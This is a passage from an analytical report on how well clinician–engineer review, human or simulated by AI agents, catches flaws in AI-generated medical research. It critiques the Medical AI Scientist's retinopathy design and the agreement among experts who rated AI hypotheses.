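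Reading the results carefully was not enough either. A clinician assessed the text of 17 written summaries for interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the published paper, and found eight satisfactory on every count. According to the run-by-run results, seven of those eight came from runs that had analysed the wrong set of eyes or included the excluded variable. Some of the errors also made so little difference to the main findings that nobody reading only the results could have seen them. The median time to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, with or without the missing 184 eyes.

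The published analysis itself had two statistical problems. Its code treated two eyes from the same patient as independent, though they are likely to fare similarly, and its model assumed that each variable's effect stays constant over time, which was not true of several variables. The agent copied the first problem and never tested for the second. When the researchers later told it to run such checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. A statistician on the review could therefore achieve a lot just by asking for the right tests.

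Wu, Fu and colleagues recommend that an expert check the formula, the rules for including patients and the accuracy calculation before anyone reports a result. They warn that checking code line by line uses up much of the time the agent saves. They tested one model on one already cleaned dataset. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and the same model might make more on messier data.

### Sorting the flaws

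| Flaw | Fact that exposes it | Who could have seen it | When someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma seems to lower pneumonia risk | Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care | Clinician and engineer together | During the project, before use on patients |
| Chest pain and lung disease seem to lower it too | These patients probably got earlier care | Clinician and engineer together | About 20 years later |
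| Cost stands in for illness | Health systems spend less on equally ill Black patients | Clinician and engineer together, if the clinician knows the research | After widespread use |
| Drains give away a collapsed lung | Doctors insert the drain after the diagnosis | Clinician, if aware that models exploit such clues | Before training, in the 2026 experiment |
| Children's scans serve as the comparison | The patients' ages | Either one | After publication |
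| Test images also appear in the training data | The collections overlap | Engineer | After publication |
| 184 eyes are missing | A strict inequality in the code | Engineer | In a check against a known analysis |
| The formula includes the number of injections | The plan excludes it | Engineer | In a check against a known analysis |
| Better starting sight seems to shorten good vision | Doctors would expect the opposite | Clinician | In a check against a known analysis |

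The labels in the third column are judgements, and some are debatable. An engineer with years of experience in chest imaging would know about drains, and a clinician who writes code could have found the missing eyes. The labels also don't show how clinicians and engineers can divide the work within a case. With asthma, the modellers noticed that something was odd and the doctors knew why. With the reversed finding about eyesight, a clinician could have noticed the problem and an engineer could have explained it. In both cases, whoever notices the problem needs a way to reach whoever can explain it, and the pneumonia project had regular meetings for that.

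The materials reviewers needed to catch each flaw varied even more than the expertise they needed. Depending on the flaw, they had to see the learned rules, the source of the images, what the algorithm predicted, or the code. A clinician and an engineer who received only a summary and an accuracy score would have missed most of the flaws in the table.

### How far the cases can be trusted

These cases are public because somebody eventually found the flaw, so they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss one. That estimate would require counting all the flawed proposals that reviewers saw, including those whose flaws nobody has discovered. The Moorfields study has a fixed number of runs, but it measures how often the agent went wrong, not how often reviewers missed an error. The people checking the agent also had a published analysis to compare its work with, which reviewers of a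 new proposal don't have.

False rejections are also missing, and even the drugs that experts chose in the Co-Scientist work provide no evidence about the ones they rejected.

Hindsight also makes the flaws look easier to find than they were. After the explanation that cost is a poor measure of illness, it seems obvious that a clinician and an engineer would have realised it together. Yet the tool was widely used for years, even though the facts needed to spot the problem were available throughout. Someone inside one of the companies may have objected and lost the argument. Outsiders are unlikely to find out, because the researchers did not name the algorithm and, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight leading US health insurers declined to comment.

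The cost case offers some evidence of how clinicians respond to a flawed tool. For patients above the 55th percentile of risk, the hospital showed doctors information from the patient's records and asked them to consider enrolment. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking patients at random among those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%. The doctors corrected only a small part of the bias, although they were well placed to see how ill each person was. They considered patients one at a time, which makes it hard to notice that a score is wrong for a whole group, and their task did not include questioning what the score measured.

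## Software that plays both the clinician and the engineer

The Medical AI Scientist, built by Wu and colleagues, takes a research task and produces a draft paper without human help. Its first part proposes an idea, the second writes and runs the code, and the third writes the manuscript. The simulated clinician and engineer work in the first part, before any experiment starts.

The system has three modes. In reproduction mode, it re-implements a published method. In innovation mode, the user supplies a task, a dataset and reference papers, and the system designs something new. In exploration mode, the user supplies only the task and the dataset, and the system finds the papers itself.

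### From a task to a research plan

Exploration mode uses every stage of the idea-proposing part:

1. The Analyzer searches the medical and technical literature and writes a structured description of the task. It covers the disease, the data, the way to evaluate results, and clinical needs that the user left unstated.
2. The Explorer looks for recent computing techniques that suit the problem, and for working code for each one it picks.
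3. The Preparer gathers the relevant papers and their code. The Surveyor then reduces each paper to its main contribution and method, strips out the vocabulary of its field so that wording doesn't sway the choice of method, and links the method to its mathematics and to a piece of code.
4. The Generator writes the idea. The co-reasoning happens here.
5. The Assessor checks whether the idea is consistent, whether evidence supports it and whether the system could build it. It also runs an ethics check.

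Innovation mode starts at the third stage, so it skips the Analyzer, the only stage whose description includes working out what clinicians need. The clinical side then depends on the user's task description, the reference papers and whatever the Generator adds.

Wu and colleagues describe the Generator's work in general terms. It matches the task's difficulties to available techniques, adds clinical considerations to keep the idea relevant and plausible, and searches for existing methods to fill in the technical detail. The loop continues until the idea is coherent in its clinical validity, methodological soundness and feasibility. They do not give a maximum number of rounds or a score that an idea must reach. They also do not specify whether the clinician and the engineer are two agents with separate instructions or one agent that takes each perspective in turn.

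The stopping rule matters because coherence is a weak test. A mistaken idea can be coherent if both sides accept the same mistake. Two human reviewers can also finish by reporting that they disagree, which shows the funder where the risk lies. The published description of the Generator doesn't include that outcome.

The Assessor sends a weak idea back for refinement but rejects an unethical one outright. So a clinically irrelevant idea would return to the Generator for rewriting, and the new version might be better argued but no more useful.

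The ethics check enforces "biomedical research standards", which Wu and colleagues do not list. Their scoring guide defines ethicality as responsible handling of medical data and constraints, and a separate agent later documents each dataset's origin, licence and ethical approval. These requirements matter, but a proposal can meet them all and still be unsafe, for example by producing a model that often misses severe disease. Wu and colleagues do not report how many ideas the check rejected, so readers cannot tell whether it ever stopped an unsafe idea or how often it rejected a sound one.

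### What the two sides exchange

The project's website, CUHK AIM Group's *Medical AI Scientist*, shows one idea before and after the exchange. The task came from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions for testing software, and required finding short factual answers in a text. The system's first idea was to train a model to select an answer and check it against a graph of evidence from the same document, but it was vague about how the model would recognise two names for the same thing.

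The system then consulted four papers, two labelled medical and two labelled engineering. One medical paper supported moving beyond extracting a single phrase and then making fragile corrections. The other reported gains from information about vocabulary and grammar. One engineering paper gave a method for scoring a phrase as a unit instead of scoring its start and end separately, and the other, on machine translation, gave one for aligning the words of a question with the words of a text. The final idea combined these with a component for handling synonyms and variant spellings. Human evaluators scored it 23, against 14 for the better of the ideas from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

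The final idea is more specific than the first and probably easier to build. But both "medical" papers are about software that answers biomedical questions. As the website summarises them, neither contributed a fact about a disease, a treatment or a patient. In this case the simulated clinician acted more like a second engineer who specialises in medical text. A clinician might have asked who would use the answers and what would happen when one was wrong, but the published exchange addresses neither question.

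### How the ideas scored

To test the system, Wu and colleagues assembled Med-AI Bench from 57 published papers. The papers cover 19 tasks and six kinds of data, including images, surgical videos and health records. Each task has an easy, a medium and a hard paper, and each paper yields three cases with different inputs, for a total of 171 cases.

The difficulty ratings reflect how hard a method is to implement, so a hard case may be clinically simple. The tasks come from surveys of established areas of medical AI. Because the benchmark supplies the problems, it is a poor test of whether a system would choose a pointless one.

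The comparison models were GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, two leading models of 2025, given equivalent prompts. Model judges and three blinded human experts scored the ideas from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Only innovation and exploration modes call for new ideas, so these scores should cover at most 114 cases. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for innovation mode and the second for exploration mode.

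| Criterion | System, by model judges | Highest comparison score, by model judges | System, by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity (completeness and ease of implementation) | 4.61 and 4.74 | 3.58 | 4.65 and 4.68 |
| Novelty | 4.07 and 4.07 | 3.42 | 4.40 and 4.32 |
| Interpretability | 3.83 and 3.81 | 3.42 | 3.81 (innovation) |
| Ethicality | 3.39 and 3.64 | 3.05 | up to 4.39 |
| Robustness across patients and hospitals | 3.44 and 3.56 | 3.19 | up to 3.90 |
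| Utility (potential for real clinical use) | 3.56 and 3.61 | 3.44 | 3.93 (innovation) |

The system led on every criterion, but its lead was smallest on utility, where a clinician's contribution should matter most. In the model judges' scores, it led by more than a point on maturity and at least 0.65 on novelty, but perhaps by as little as 0.12 on utility. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the human experts also saw only moderate gains in utility and interpretability. A system that looks up papers and code and repeatedly revises its ideas would probably produce more complete proposals than a single model even if its clinical reasoning added nothing.

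The small lead on utility could also reflect who the raters were. Wu and colleagues describe the human experts as "professional clinical AI scientists" and do not say that any of them were required to practise medicine. People who don't treat patients may find it hard to tell a useful idea from one that only sounds useful.

The human scores for novelty and maturity varied little. For novelty in innovation mode, the mean was 4.40 and the standard deviation 0.49. That is the smallest standard deviation whole-number scores with that mean can have, and it occurs only if every score is a 4 or a 5. The same is true of the other novelty score and both maturity scores. It seems that no expert gave any of the system's ideas a 3 or lower on either criterion, unless the published figures average several raters' scores before calculating the spread.

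Wu and colleagues take the low variance as a sign of consistent quality. But it also means that these two scales barely separated the system's better ideas from its worse ones, and a review before an experiment has to separate them. They write that attaching evidence to each idea "ensured high inter-rater reliability", but they report no agreement coefficient. A coefficient is essential with scores like these, because two raters who each gave 5s to a random 40% of ideas and 4s to the rest would agree 52% of the time by chance.

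The model judges need a similar check. *Automating expert level medical reasoning evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of up to 0.87 between its model judge and experts. Wu and colleagues give no equivalent figure, and their averages suggest that the two kinds of rater sometimes scored differently. The model judges gave ethicality in innovation mode the lowest score in the table, while the human experts gave the system up to 4.39 for ethicality in one mode.

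The blinding may also have been imperfect. In the example Wu and colleagues publish, the system's idea has a list of medical and engineering references, while the ideas from GPT-5 and Gemini are labeled "No evidence traceable". If the experts saw the ideas with their references, they could have guessed which came from the new system. They may also have rewarded ideas for having references without checking whether those references supported the design.

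The largest gap is that Wu and colleagues did not run the system without the co-reasoning. They credit the co-reasoning with reducing hallucinations (invented or unsupported claims), but report no hallucination rate with or without it.

### Whether the ideas ran, and how the papers fared

The system's code ran more reliably than the comparison models' code. Across 57 research cases, its success rate was 91% in reproduction mode, 93% in innovation mode and 86% in exploration mode. The corresponding rates were 72%, 60% and 75% for GPT-5, and 40%, 49% and 53% for Gemini. A run counted as a success if training finished, the model's error fell steadily and the program saved a usable model.

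This is a sensible test of engineering, but it would miss the errors that a clinician and an engineer most need to catch. A COVID-19 model that had learned to tell children from adults would train smoothly, and so would a model tested on its own training images.

Model judges also scored how faithfully the code followed the plan and how complete it was. In exploration mode, the system scored 3.72 for faithfulness and 4.09 for completeness, which only matched OpenAI's model. Wu and colleagues attribute the faithful code partly to repeated deliberation between clinician and engineer. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the tie, because exploration mode is where the system has the most work to do before it settles on an idea.

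Ten researchers in AI for healthcare rated 20 finished manuscripts on grading diabetic retinopathy without knowing their origin. The system wrote five and people wrote 15, five each from the conferences MICCAI, ISBI and BIBM. The system's papers scored about as well as the others on novelty, reproducibility, coherence and clarity, but slightly lower on coverage, or how thorough the experiments were (3.44 against 3.68). None of the five criteria concerned safety or usefulness to patients, so even a practising ophthalmologist could have recorded a clinical objection only in the written comments.

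Wu and colleagues also report that the system's papers received a mean score of 4.60 on a scale of 0 to 10 from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer. The MICCAI papers averaged 4.86, the BIBM papers 4.06 and the ISBI papers 3.74. One of the system's manuscripts also passed peer review at ICAIS 2025, a conference on AI scientists that accepted 36.8% of its submissions. Wu and colleagues concede that the system's methods do not yet match the best in the field and that they tested them only on predefined datasets.

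### A retinopathy design and its "neuro" path

The system's most detailed medical example is a design for grading diabetic retinopathy. It used APTOS 2019, a public collection of photographs of the back of the eye (fundus photographs). The model has to sort each photograph into one of five grades of severity.

The clinical side contributed the fact that diabetes damages nerve cells in the retina as well as blood vessels. The engineering side turned this into a network with two paths, called NVD-DiffNet. The "vascular" path examines a photograph at 512×512 pixels for small signs of vessel damage, using diffusion, a technique in which a network learns to remove noise step by step. The "neuro" path shrinks the photograph to 128×128 pixels and summarises it in a list of numbers meant to capture diffuse stress in the retina and the structural condition of the optic nerve. The network feeds these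 numbers into every block of the vascular path so that the overall state of the eye guides the search for small lesions.

The exchange also dealt with a shortage of photographs of the most severe stage, proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow. A model trained on such data can score well overall while misgrading the patients most likely to go blind. The design therefore uses focal loss, which multiplies each photograph's contribution to training by (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct grade. A photograph graded correctly with 90% confidence keeps 1% of its normal weight, while one at 50% keeps 25%. This remedy suits the clinical concern well, though an engineer could have found the shortage by counting the labels.

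The neuro path is harder to defend. The following criticism is this report's own inference from relevant eye research, none of which mentions NVD-DiffNet.

The system supported the neuro path with one medical paper. Its other four references are technical papers about brain scans, microscopy, heart scans and ovarian ultrasound. In the medical paper, *Retinal Ganglion Cell Senescence Links Diabetes to Retinal Neurodegeneration*, Suzumura, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) gave mice diabetes and measured the electrical response of their retinas to light. They also studied rat nerve cells in dishes. The paper is good support for the claim that diabetes harms retinal nerve cells, but its methods include no fundus photographs of mice or people.

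Eye specialists mostly look for this damage by other means. *A New Approach to Staging Diabetic Eye Disease* (Channa, Wolf and colleagues, 2023) reports that a panel of experts selected the most promising ways to measure nerve damage and swelling in diabetic eyes. The panel chose several scanning methods, a test of the retina's electrical response and a test of its sensitivity to light, but not fundus photographs. The strongest evidence was for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to scan the retina in cross-section and measure the thickness of its layers.

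*Diabetes-Driven Retinal Neurodegeneration* (Viganò, Galbiati and colleagues, 2025) describes an early phase in which the back of the eye looks normal on examination, but patients already have reduced contrast sensitivity and altered colour vision. OCT can show early thinning of the nerve layers. *Recent Advances and Clinical Application of Color Scanning Laser Ophthalmoscope* notes that defects in the nerve fibre layer are relatively hard to detect in conventional photographs, even in other eye diseases.

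Shrinking the photograph makes the problem worse, though perhaps not by much. The fundus photographs in *Applying artificial intelligence to disease staging*, another study of retinopathy, were 2,720 pixels wide. Reducing one to 128 pixels would merge about 450 original pixels into each new one, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, would be only 15 to 20 pixels across. On the APTOS photographs, *A graph convolutional network with dynamic weight fusion of multi-scale local features* found that grading accuracy rose from 84.31% to 85.94% when the input increased from 224 to 352 pixels. But that gain probably came from small lesions, which NVD-DiffNet can still detect through its other path. A faint change across the whole retina could survive the shrinking.

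The more serious problem is that the network's training labels are severity grades. *Report From the 2022 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Diabetic Retinal Disease* explains that the standard photographic scales reveal only vessel damage, and Channa and colleagues found no established association between nerve damage on OCT and the severity grade. Training therefore does not reward the neuro path for detecting nerve damage. The path will learn any broad feature that helps predict the grade, which might be large haemorrhages, scars from laser treatment or the colour cast of a particular camera.

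### The case for reading nerve damage from photographs

However, photographs can sometimes show nerve damage in people with diabetes. In *Early inner retinal thinning and cardiovascular autonomic dysfunction in type 2 diabetes* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2017), two ophthalmologists examined retinal photographs of people with diabetes but no glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. They found nerve-fibre defects in some patients, who also had thinner nerve layers on OCT. These were red-free photographs, though, which use filtered light to bring out the nerve fibres, and the study excluded patients whose defects were ambiguous.

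Software may also detect what people can't. In *Deep Learning-Based Generation of Retinal Nerve Fibre Layer Thickness Maps*, Ohn, Jun and colleagues (2026) paired fundus photographs with OCT maps from 5,000 people with glaucoma. Their best network generated maps from the photographs alone, with a structural similarity to the real maps of 0.92, where 1 is identical. They caution that nobody has validated the maps for clinical use and that a photograph records only light reflected from the surface.

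*Deep learning and optical coherence tomography in glaucoma* describes an earlier network that estimated the average thickness of the nerve-fibre layer from photographs of the optic disc. Its estimates correlated well with OCT measurements (r = 0.832) and were wrong by 7.39 microns on average.

An error of that size is tolerable in glaucoma, which can destroy much of the layer, but early diabetic damage is much slighter. In a four-year study of 45 people with diabetes and little or no retinopathy, nerve layers thinned by about 0.25 to 0.29 microns a year, according to *Can continuous glucose monitoring-derived glycemic variability predict retinal neurodegeneration earlier than HbA1c*. At that rate, it would take 25 to 30 years for the thinning to equal the network's average error. Channa and colleagues cite a faster rate of 0.99 microns a year in eyes with mild to moderate retinopathy, which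 would take more than seven years. (That figure is for a neighbouring layer, so the comparison is rough.)

The glaucoma networks also learned from OCT measurements of the photographed eyes, while NVD-DiffNet has no such measurements to train on. A similar dataset for diabetes could give the neuro path a real training target. Even without one, OCT scans of a few hundred of the photographed eyes would show whether the neuro path's numbers track nerve-layer thickness at all.

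NVD-DiffNet may still grade retinopathy well. Wu and colleagues report competitive results on the rarer stages, though their account of the example gives no figures. In notes published with the example, a human expert credits the system's draft paper with ablations that support the two-path design. But a drop in accuracy without the neuro path would show only that a view of the whole photograph helps. The fault is in the explanation, and a clinic that believed it might treat the model as an early warning of nerve damage, which nobody has tested it for.

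Catching this flaw takes both clinical and engineering knowledge. An ophthalmologist knows that the severity grade describes blood vessels and that specialists look for early nerve damage with OCT. An engineer knows that a network learns to predict its labels, whatever name its designer gives to each part. Discussion between a clinician and an engineer ought to bring out this kind of flaw, yet the simulated pair built the design around it and the Assessor let it through. In the notes, the human expert even praised the paper for being grounded in "retinal pathophysiology rather than purely engineering metrics". One example can't establish how often this happens, but Wu and colleagues chose it to illustrate the co-reasoning.

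### Whether two roles amount to two reviewers

For the same task, Wu and colleagues print a summary of what GPT-5 proposed when it worked alone, and the proposal appears very similar to NVD-DiffNet. It too has a global path for "neuro-vascular changes" that guides a local diffusion process for vessel lesions. (The system's own entry in that comparison is a different design.) If GPT-5 arrives at the neuro path without co-reasoning, the exchange may simply have found references for something the underlying model already tended to propose. The summary is only a few words long, so this is weak evidence at most.

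All of the system's agents run on general-purpose language models, such as GPT-5 in Wu and colleagues' example, and prompts assign their specialist roles. If the same model plays both the clinician and the engineer, any factual error in the model can affect both reviews, with nothing to prompt either one to correct it. The Moorfields study showed how persistent such errors can be, since six runs of one agent all dropped the same 184 eyes. Those runs all had the same role, but it isn't obvious that changing the role would correct an error the model can't detect. In terms of the earlier calculation, the two reviewers' misses would be positively correlated, so the second reviewer would add less than its miss rate suggests.

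According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), Google also built Co-Scientist, including its "virtual peer reviewer", on its own Gemini models. The question of independence therefore extends beyond the Medical AI Scientist.

There is still a good case for role-playing. A human pair can miss a combined flaw because each person has only half of the relevant knowledge and doesn't realise what the other needs to know. A language model was trained on both medicine and computer science, so it doesn't have this problem. It may well be able to state that severity grades describe vessels and that networks learn from labels, and fail to connect the two only because its task is to design a network. An instruction to think like a sceptical ophthalmologist could prompt the connection. On this view, the roles work like a checklist. They help when the model has left out something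 it learned in training, but do little when that knowledge is missing or wrong.

A defender of the simulated pair can also reply that the two sides retrieve medical and technical papers rather than relying on the model's memory. The retinopathy example supports this, because retrieval brought in a study that the original version of GPT-5 could not have learned of in training. Suzumura and colleagues published the study in November 2025, three months after OpenAI introduced the model.

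How much a literature search helps depends on whether the missing fact has been published. A search could have exposed the flaw in the algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness, because the evidence was already in print. It might also find a general practice, such as sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. It is less likely to show how one hospital routes its patients or which values its staff leave blank, but someone can ask a clinician who works there.

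Another limitation of retrieval is that the same model chooses what to search for and what to take from the results. In their introduction, Suzumura and colleagues write that doctors define the severity of retinopathy by the vessel damage they can see, and that OCT has revealed the thinning of the nerve layer. The system cited this paper in support of the neuro path, even though it contains both of the clinical facts that count against that path. The process lacked a reader looking for reasons the design might fail. Developers could try to supply one by instructing the clinical side to search for contrary evidence and by giving the Assessor the full papers along with the idea.

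Another remedy is to use models with different training. SmartX Lab's *Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist–Specialist Collaboration* (2026) describes GSCo, which combines a general medical model called MedDr with a set of small specialist models. The combination outperformed both general models and specialist models on their own across 32 datasets with about 260,000 test images, from radiology to dermatology. This suggests that separately trained models can contribute different information, but it does not show that two differently trained models would find more flaws in a research proposal. GSCo interprets medical images, where each case has a known answer, and its gains may come partly from the specialists' extra training rather than from the differences between the models.

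A direct test would plant known clinical, technical and combined flaws in a set of proposals, then count how many of them each review arrangement catches and how many sound proposals it rejects. It could compare three arrangements with the same computing budget: one model playing both roles, two models from different companies taking one role each, and a single model reviewing everything under one set of instructions. Another version could give the medical papers only to the clinical side and the code only to the engineering side, so that the two would have to exchange facts to find a combined flaw. Wu and colleagues ran none of these comparisons. If a single reviewer with all the documents did as well as the pair, the separate roles would add work without making the review more thorough.

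## How experts rate AI-generated medical hypotheses, and how far they agree

Several research teams have asked people to score medical ideas from AI systems. These studies are closer to review by a real clinician and engineer than simulations of such a pair are. Most of the scorers came from medicine or biology, so their ratings are mainly evidence about the clinician's part of the review.

### What the scorers thought of the ideas

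In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation to Address Challenges in Cardiotoxicity Research* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's language model GPT-4o proposed 96 hypotheses about cardiotoxicity, the damage that chemotherapy and other medicines can do to the heart. Three of the authors, a professor and two PhD students who all had medical degrees, scored each hypothesis from 1 to 5 and then agreed on a group score. They gave 13 hypotheses a 5, for "highly novel", and 62 a 4. Only five scored below 3.

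GPT-4o then picked the best hypothesis on each of five problems and wrote a study plan for it. The doctors had given one of these hypotheses a 2. That hypothesis proposed using single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity one cell at a time, to see how different cells respond to drugs that harm the heart. The plans did well on background and on alternative approaches, but four of the five got a 2 or a 3 for experimental design. One plan would have used AI to predict a patient's risk from their genes. The group couldn't tell how anyone would develop and validate the model, or recruit a large and varied enough set of patients. An engineer might have raised the objection about the model. Statisticians and a genomics specialist sat on the study's wider panel, so the doctors may have had some technical help.

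Six senior clinicians gave more middling ratings to a different set of ideas. In *Patient-Centered Research Through Artificial Intelligence to Identify Priorities in Cancer Care*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used software to find common worries in 614,464 messages from people with breast or skin cancer, and GPT-4o turned those worries into 30 research topics. Three breast oncologists scored the 15 topics on breast cancer, and three dermatologists scored the 15 on skin cancer. On a scale from 1 (exceptional) to 5 (poor), the breast cancer topics averaged 3.00 for meaningfulness and 3.29 for novelty, and the skin cancer topics averaged 2.67 and 3.09.

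Kim and colleagues describe 11 of the 30 topics as highly meaningful and novel, by which they mean that the topic scored above the average for the same cancer on both measures. If half of the topics scored above average on each measure, and the two measures were unrelated, a quarter would qualify however good or bad the whole set was. The count of 11 is therefore weak evidence of the topics' quality.

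Ke, George and colleagues (2025), in *BIODISCO*, tested a system whose agents draft a hypothesis, criticise it and refine it. Four experts in immunology and five in cardiovascular medicine rated hypotheses from their own field. Each field had five first drafts and five refined versions. The refined versions scored higher for novelty but not clearly higher for verifiability. One first draft linked a receptor called GPR153 to blood vessel damage through a single signalling pathway. The refined version added four more proteins, which makes it more original but also gives an experimenter more effects to separate.

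Google's evaluation of Co-Scientist covered only 11 research goals. The biomedical researchers who had written the goals compared Co-Scientist's proposals with those of three general-purpose models. They gave Co-Scientist an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst, and average scores of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Its rank was the best of the four, but only slightly better than 2.5, the average across all four systems. If each goal received one ranking, Co-Scientist's ranks add up to 26. A system ranked at random would average a total of 27.5, and its total would often differ from that by three or four points. Google's team cautions that the evaluation is too small to support reliable conclusions.

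Oncologists separately reviewed Co-Scientist's proposals for drug repurposing. The proposals followed the format of a Specific Aims page, the one-page summary in a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health. This format lets an oncologist judge whether a drug makes sense for a disease but has no room for data or code.

### What the scoring forms left out

| Ideas | Scorers | Criteria | Engineer among the scorers? | Safety scored? |
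|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 cardiotoxicity hypotheses (Li and colleagues) | Three people with medical degrees | Novelty, feasibility and reliability, reported as one score | No | No |
| 30 cancer research topics (Kim and colleagues) | Three breast oncologists and three dermatologists | Meaningfulness and novelty | No | No |
| 20 hypotheses, half of them refined versions (Ke and colleagues) | Four experts in immunology and five in cardiovascular medicine | Novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability | No | No |
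| Proposals for 11 research goals (Co-Scientist) | Biomedical researchers with doctorates | Preference, novelty and impact | No | No |

Google tested Co-Scientist's safety separately, with 1,200 adversarial research goals. That test mainly examined misuse rather than whether a well-meant proposal would harm patients.

One of the immunology hypotheses shows why a safety score matters. The first draft was that blocking an interaction between CTLA4 and another protein would revive exhausted T cells (a type of immune cell) in people with lung cancer. The refined version was that editing the genes of patients' own T cells to disrupt the same interaction would give better results in early clinical trials. CTLA4 acts as a brake on T cells, and existing drugs that block it can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. The refinement had moved the idea much closer to patients, but none of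 the four scores covered this risk. An immunologist would know about it but could record it only in the comments.

None of these studies compared clinician–engineer pairs with clinicians working alone on the same ideas, so they can't show what an engineer would have added.

### How closely the scorers agreed

Li and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each of their five sets of hypotheses, using a version of the coefficient for three or more raters. The coefficient ranged from 0.27 to 0.80. In the set with the lowest agreement, any two of the three doctors gave the same score about 52% of the time, compared with the 35% expected by chance.

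Some of that disagreement seems to have been about what "novel" means. The doctors gave the single-cell sequencing idea a 3, a 1 and a 4. A keyword search for it had returned 7,125 papers, but the keywords covered only the technique and "cellular response", not the heart or toxicity. One PhD student gave a 1 to each of the three hypotheses with the most search results, and the other gave them a 4, a 4 and a 3. The first student may have been judging whether the technique was new, and the second whether its use in this field was new.

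The coefficient of 0.80 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Li and colleagues link it to the clustering of the scores, but clustering raises the agreement expected by chance, which the coefficient corrects for. The article also contradicts itself on the group scores for the 20 hypotheses in this set, reporting eighteen 4s and two 3s in one place but including two 5s and a 2 in another.

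Kim and colleagues report the spread of scores instead of an agreement coefficient. One of their best-rated topics was whether teaching patients to use a skin cancer cream helps them stick with the treatment. Its novelty score had a mean of 2.33 and a standard deviation of 1.53, so the three whole-number scores must have been 1, 2 and 4. One dermatologist therefore considered the topic exceptionally novel, while another rated it one step above the worst mark. Across all 30 topics, the experts' novelty scores correlated only weakly with whether a literature search found earlier work (0.28, which could be due to chance).

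Ke and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for generous and harsh raters. It treats each score as depending on three things:

tendency to score highly = effect of the criterion + leniency of the rater + quality of the hypothesis on that criterion

Adjusting for raters' leniency prevents a hypothesis from looking good just because lenient people rated it. But if two raters put the same two hypotheses in opposite orders, the adjustment can't settle which rater is right. In the raw scores, the cardiovascular experts were divided over the novelty of some hypotheses, while the immunologists gave consistently high marks.

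Experts outside medicine disagree in this way too. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *GROUND, ITERATE, TRACE*, reanalysed expert ratings of 98 research ideas about language processing, a branch of computer science. Half of the ideas came from AI and half from people, and most had only two ratings. The team repeatedly split each idea's ratings into two random groups and checked whether the groups ranked the ideas similarly. The average correlation was 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility. A review pair would need its engineer most when judging feasibility, so the low correlation there is a bad sign for the technical half of the review too. However, the ideas were not medical, and the experts were not checking code or data.

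The most relevant safety figures come from a study of health advice, *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which four physicians rated AI-written health summaries for 31 real people, with three versions of each summary. The physicians specialised in internal or family medicine and averaged almost 12 years' experience. The second column below gives the reliability of their average score, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The third column shows how reliable one physician's score would be, calculated from those figures.

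| Criterion | Average of four physicians | One physician |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.653 | 0.32 |
| Context | 0.478 | 0.19 |
| Harm | 0.416 | 0.15 |
| Personalisation | 0.387 | 0.14 |
| Justifiability | −0.088 | About 0 |

The physicians agreed moderately on whether a summary was relevant, but not at all on whether its claims were justified. Narayanswamy and colleagues suggest that each physician has a different threshold for what counts as justified. That can be only part of the explanation, because this type of coefficient does not fall when one physician is stricter than another by a constant amount. The physicians must have disagreed about which summaries were better justified, or the summaries must have varied too little in this respect for the coefficient to show agreement.

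Yet the same scores were good enough to compare the three versions. Summaries that drew on predictions from a model of the wearable data scored significantly better than summaries without them on all five criteria, including justifiability. Random disagreements largely cancel out when researchers average hundreds of scores to compare two systems, but not when one or two people decide what happens to a single proposal, as a review pair does.

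### When a case falls outside the reviewer's specialty

Clinicians may also disagree because some are judging cases they seldom see. Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, built software that imitates patients. They asked three physicians to choose the more realistic of two versions of a simulated patient's reply in 41 conversations, or mark the two as "comparable". One physician, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 of the 41 as comparable, mostly in cases outside gastroenterology. The gastroenterologist explained that, after many years without seeing a patient with a heart or lung problem, it was hard to know how a typical one would talk.

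Agreement among the three was close to zero (0.06) on a coefficient designed to handle lopsided answers. It rose to 0.48 when Won and colleagues left out the 22 conversations, and they conclude that the disagreement came from the limits of specialty rather than a real conflict of opinion.

The other two physicians' answers don't fit that conclusion well. They agreed with each other in 41.5% of all the conversations and in 42.1% of the remaining 19, so selecting cases that suited the gastroenterologist barely changed how often they agreed. The coefficient rose because both of them agreed with the gastroenterologist much more often. Some of that rise was automatic, since leaving out every case the gastroenterologist marked as a tie removed many chances to disagree with that physician. The paper's appendix also identifies the gastroenterologist as Physician 1 in one place and Physician 2 in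 another, which makes the link to specialty less certain. The study provides better evidence that specialists hold back outside their field than that they agree within it.

It is sensible for a physician who can't tell which of two replies is better to rate them "comparable", but that rating can also mean the replies are equally good. If a review form offers only "pass" and "reject", a clinician who can't judge a proposal will probably pass it, and the team will read that as clinical approval. A gastroenterologist asked about ripasudil, for example, might not know how hard it is to get a drug to the back of the eye. Ke and colleagues handled this better by letting experts skip any question and state their confidence in each rating. A clinician–engineer pair could do the same, and send a proposal to another specialist when its clinician reports low confidence.

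### What low agreement does to a veto

Suppose that each clinician rejects 30% of proposals, and that any two clinicians' verdicts agree with a coefficient of 0.27, the lowest value in the cardiotoxicity study. If one clinician has rejected a proposal, the chance that another would reject it too is:

rejection rate + coefficient × (1 − rejection rate) = 0.3 + 0.27 × 0.7 ≈ 0.49

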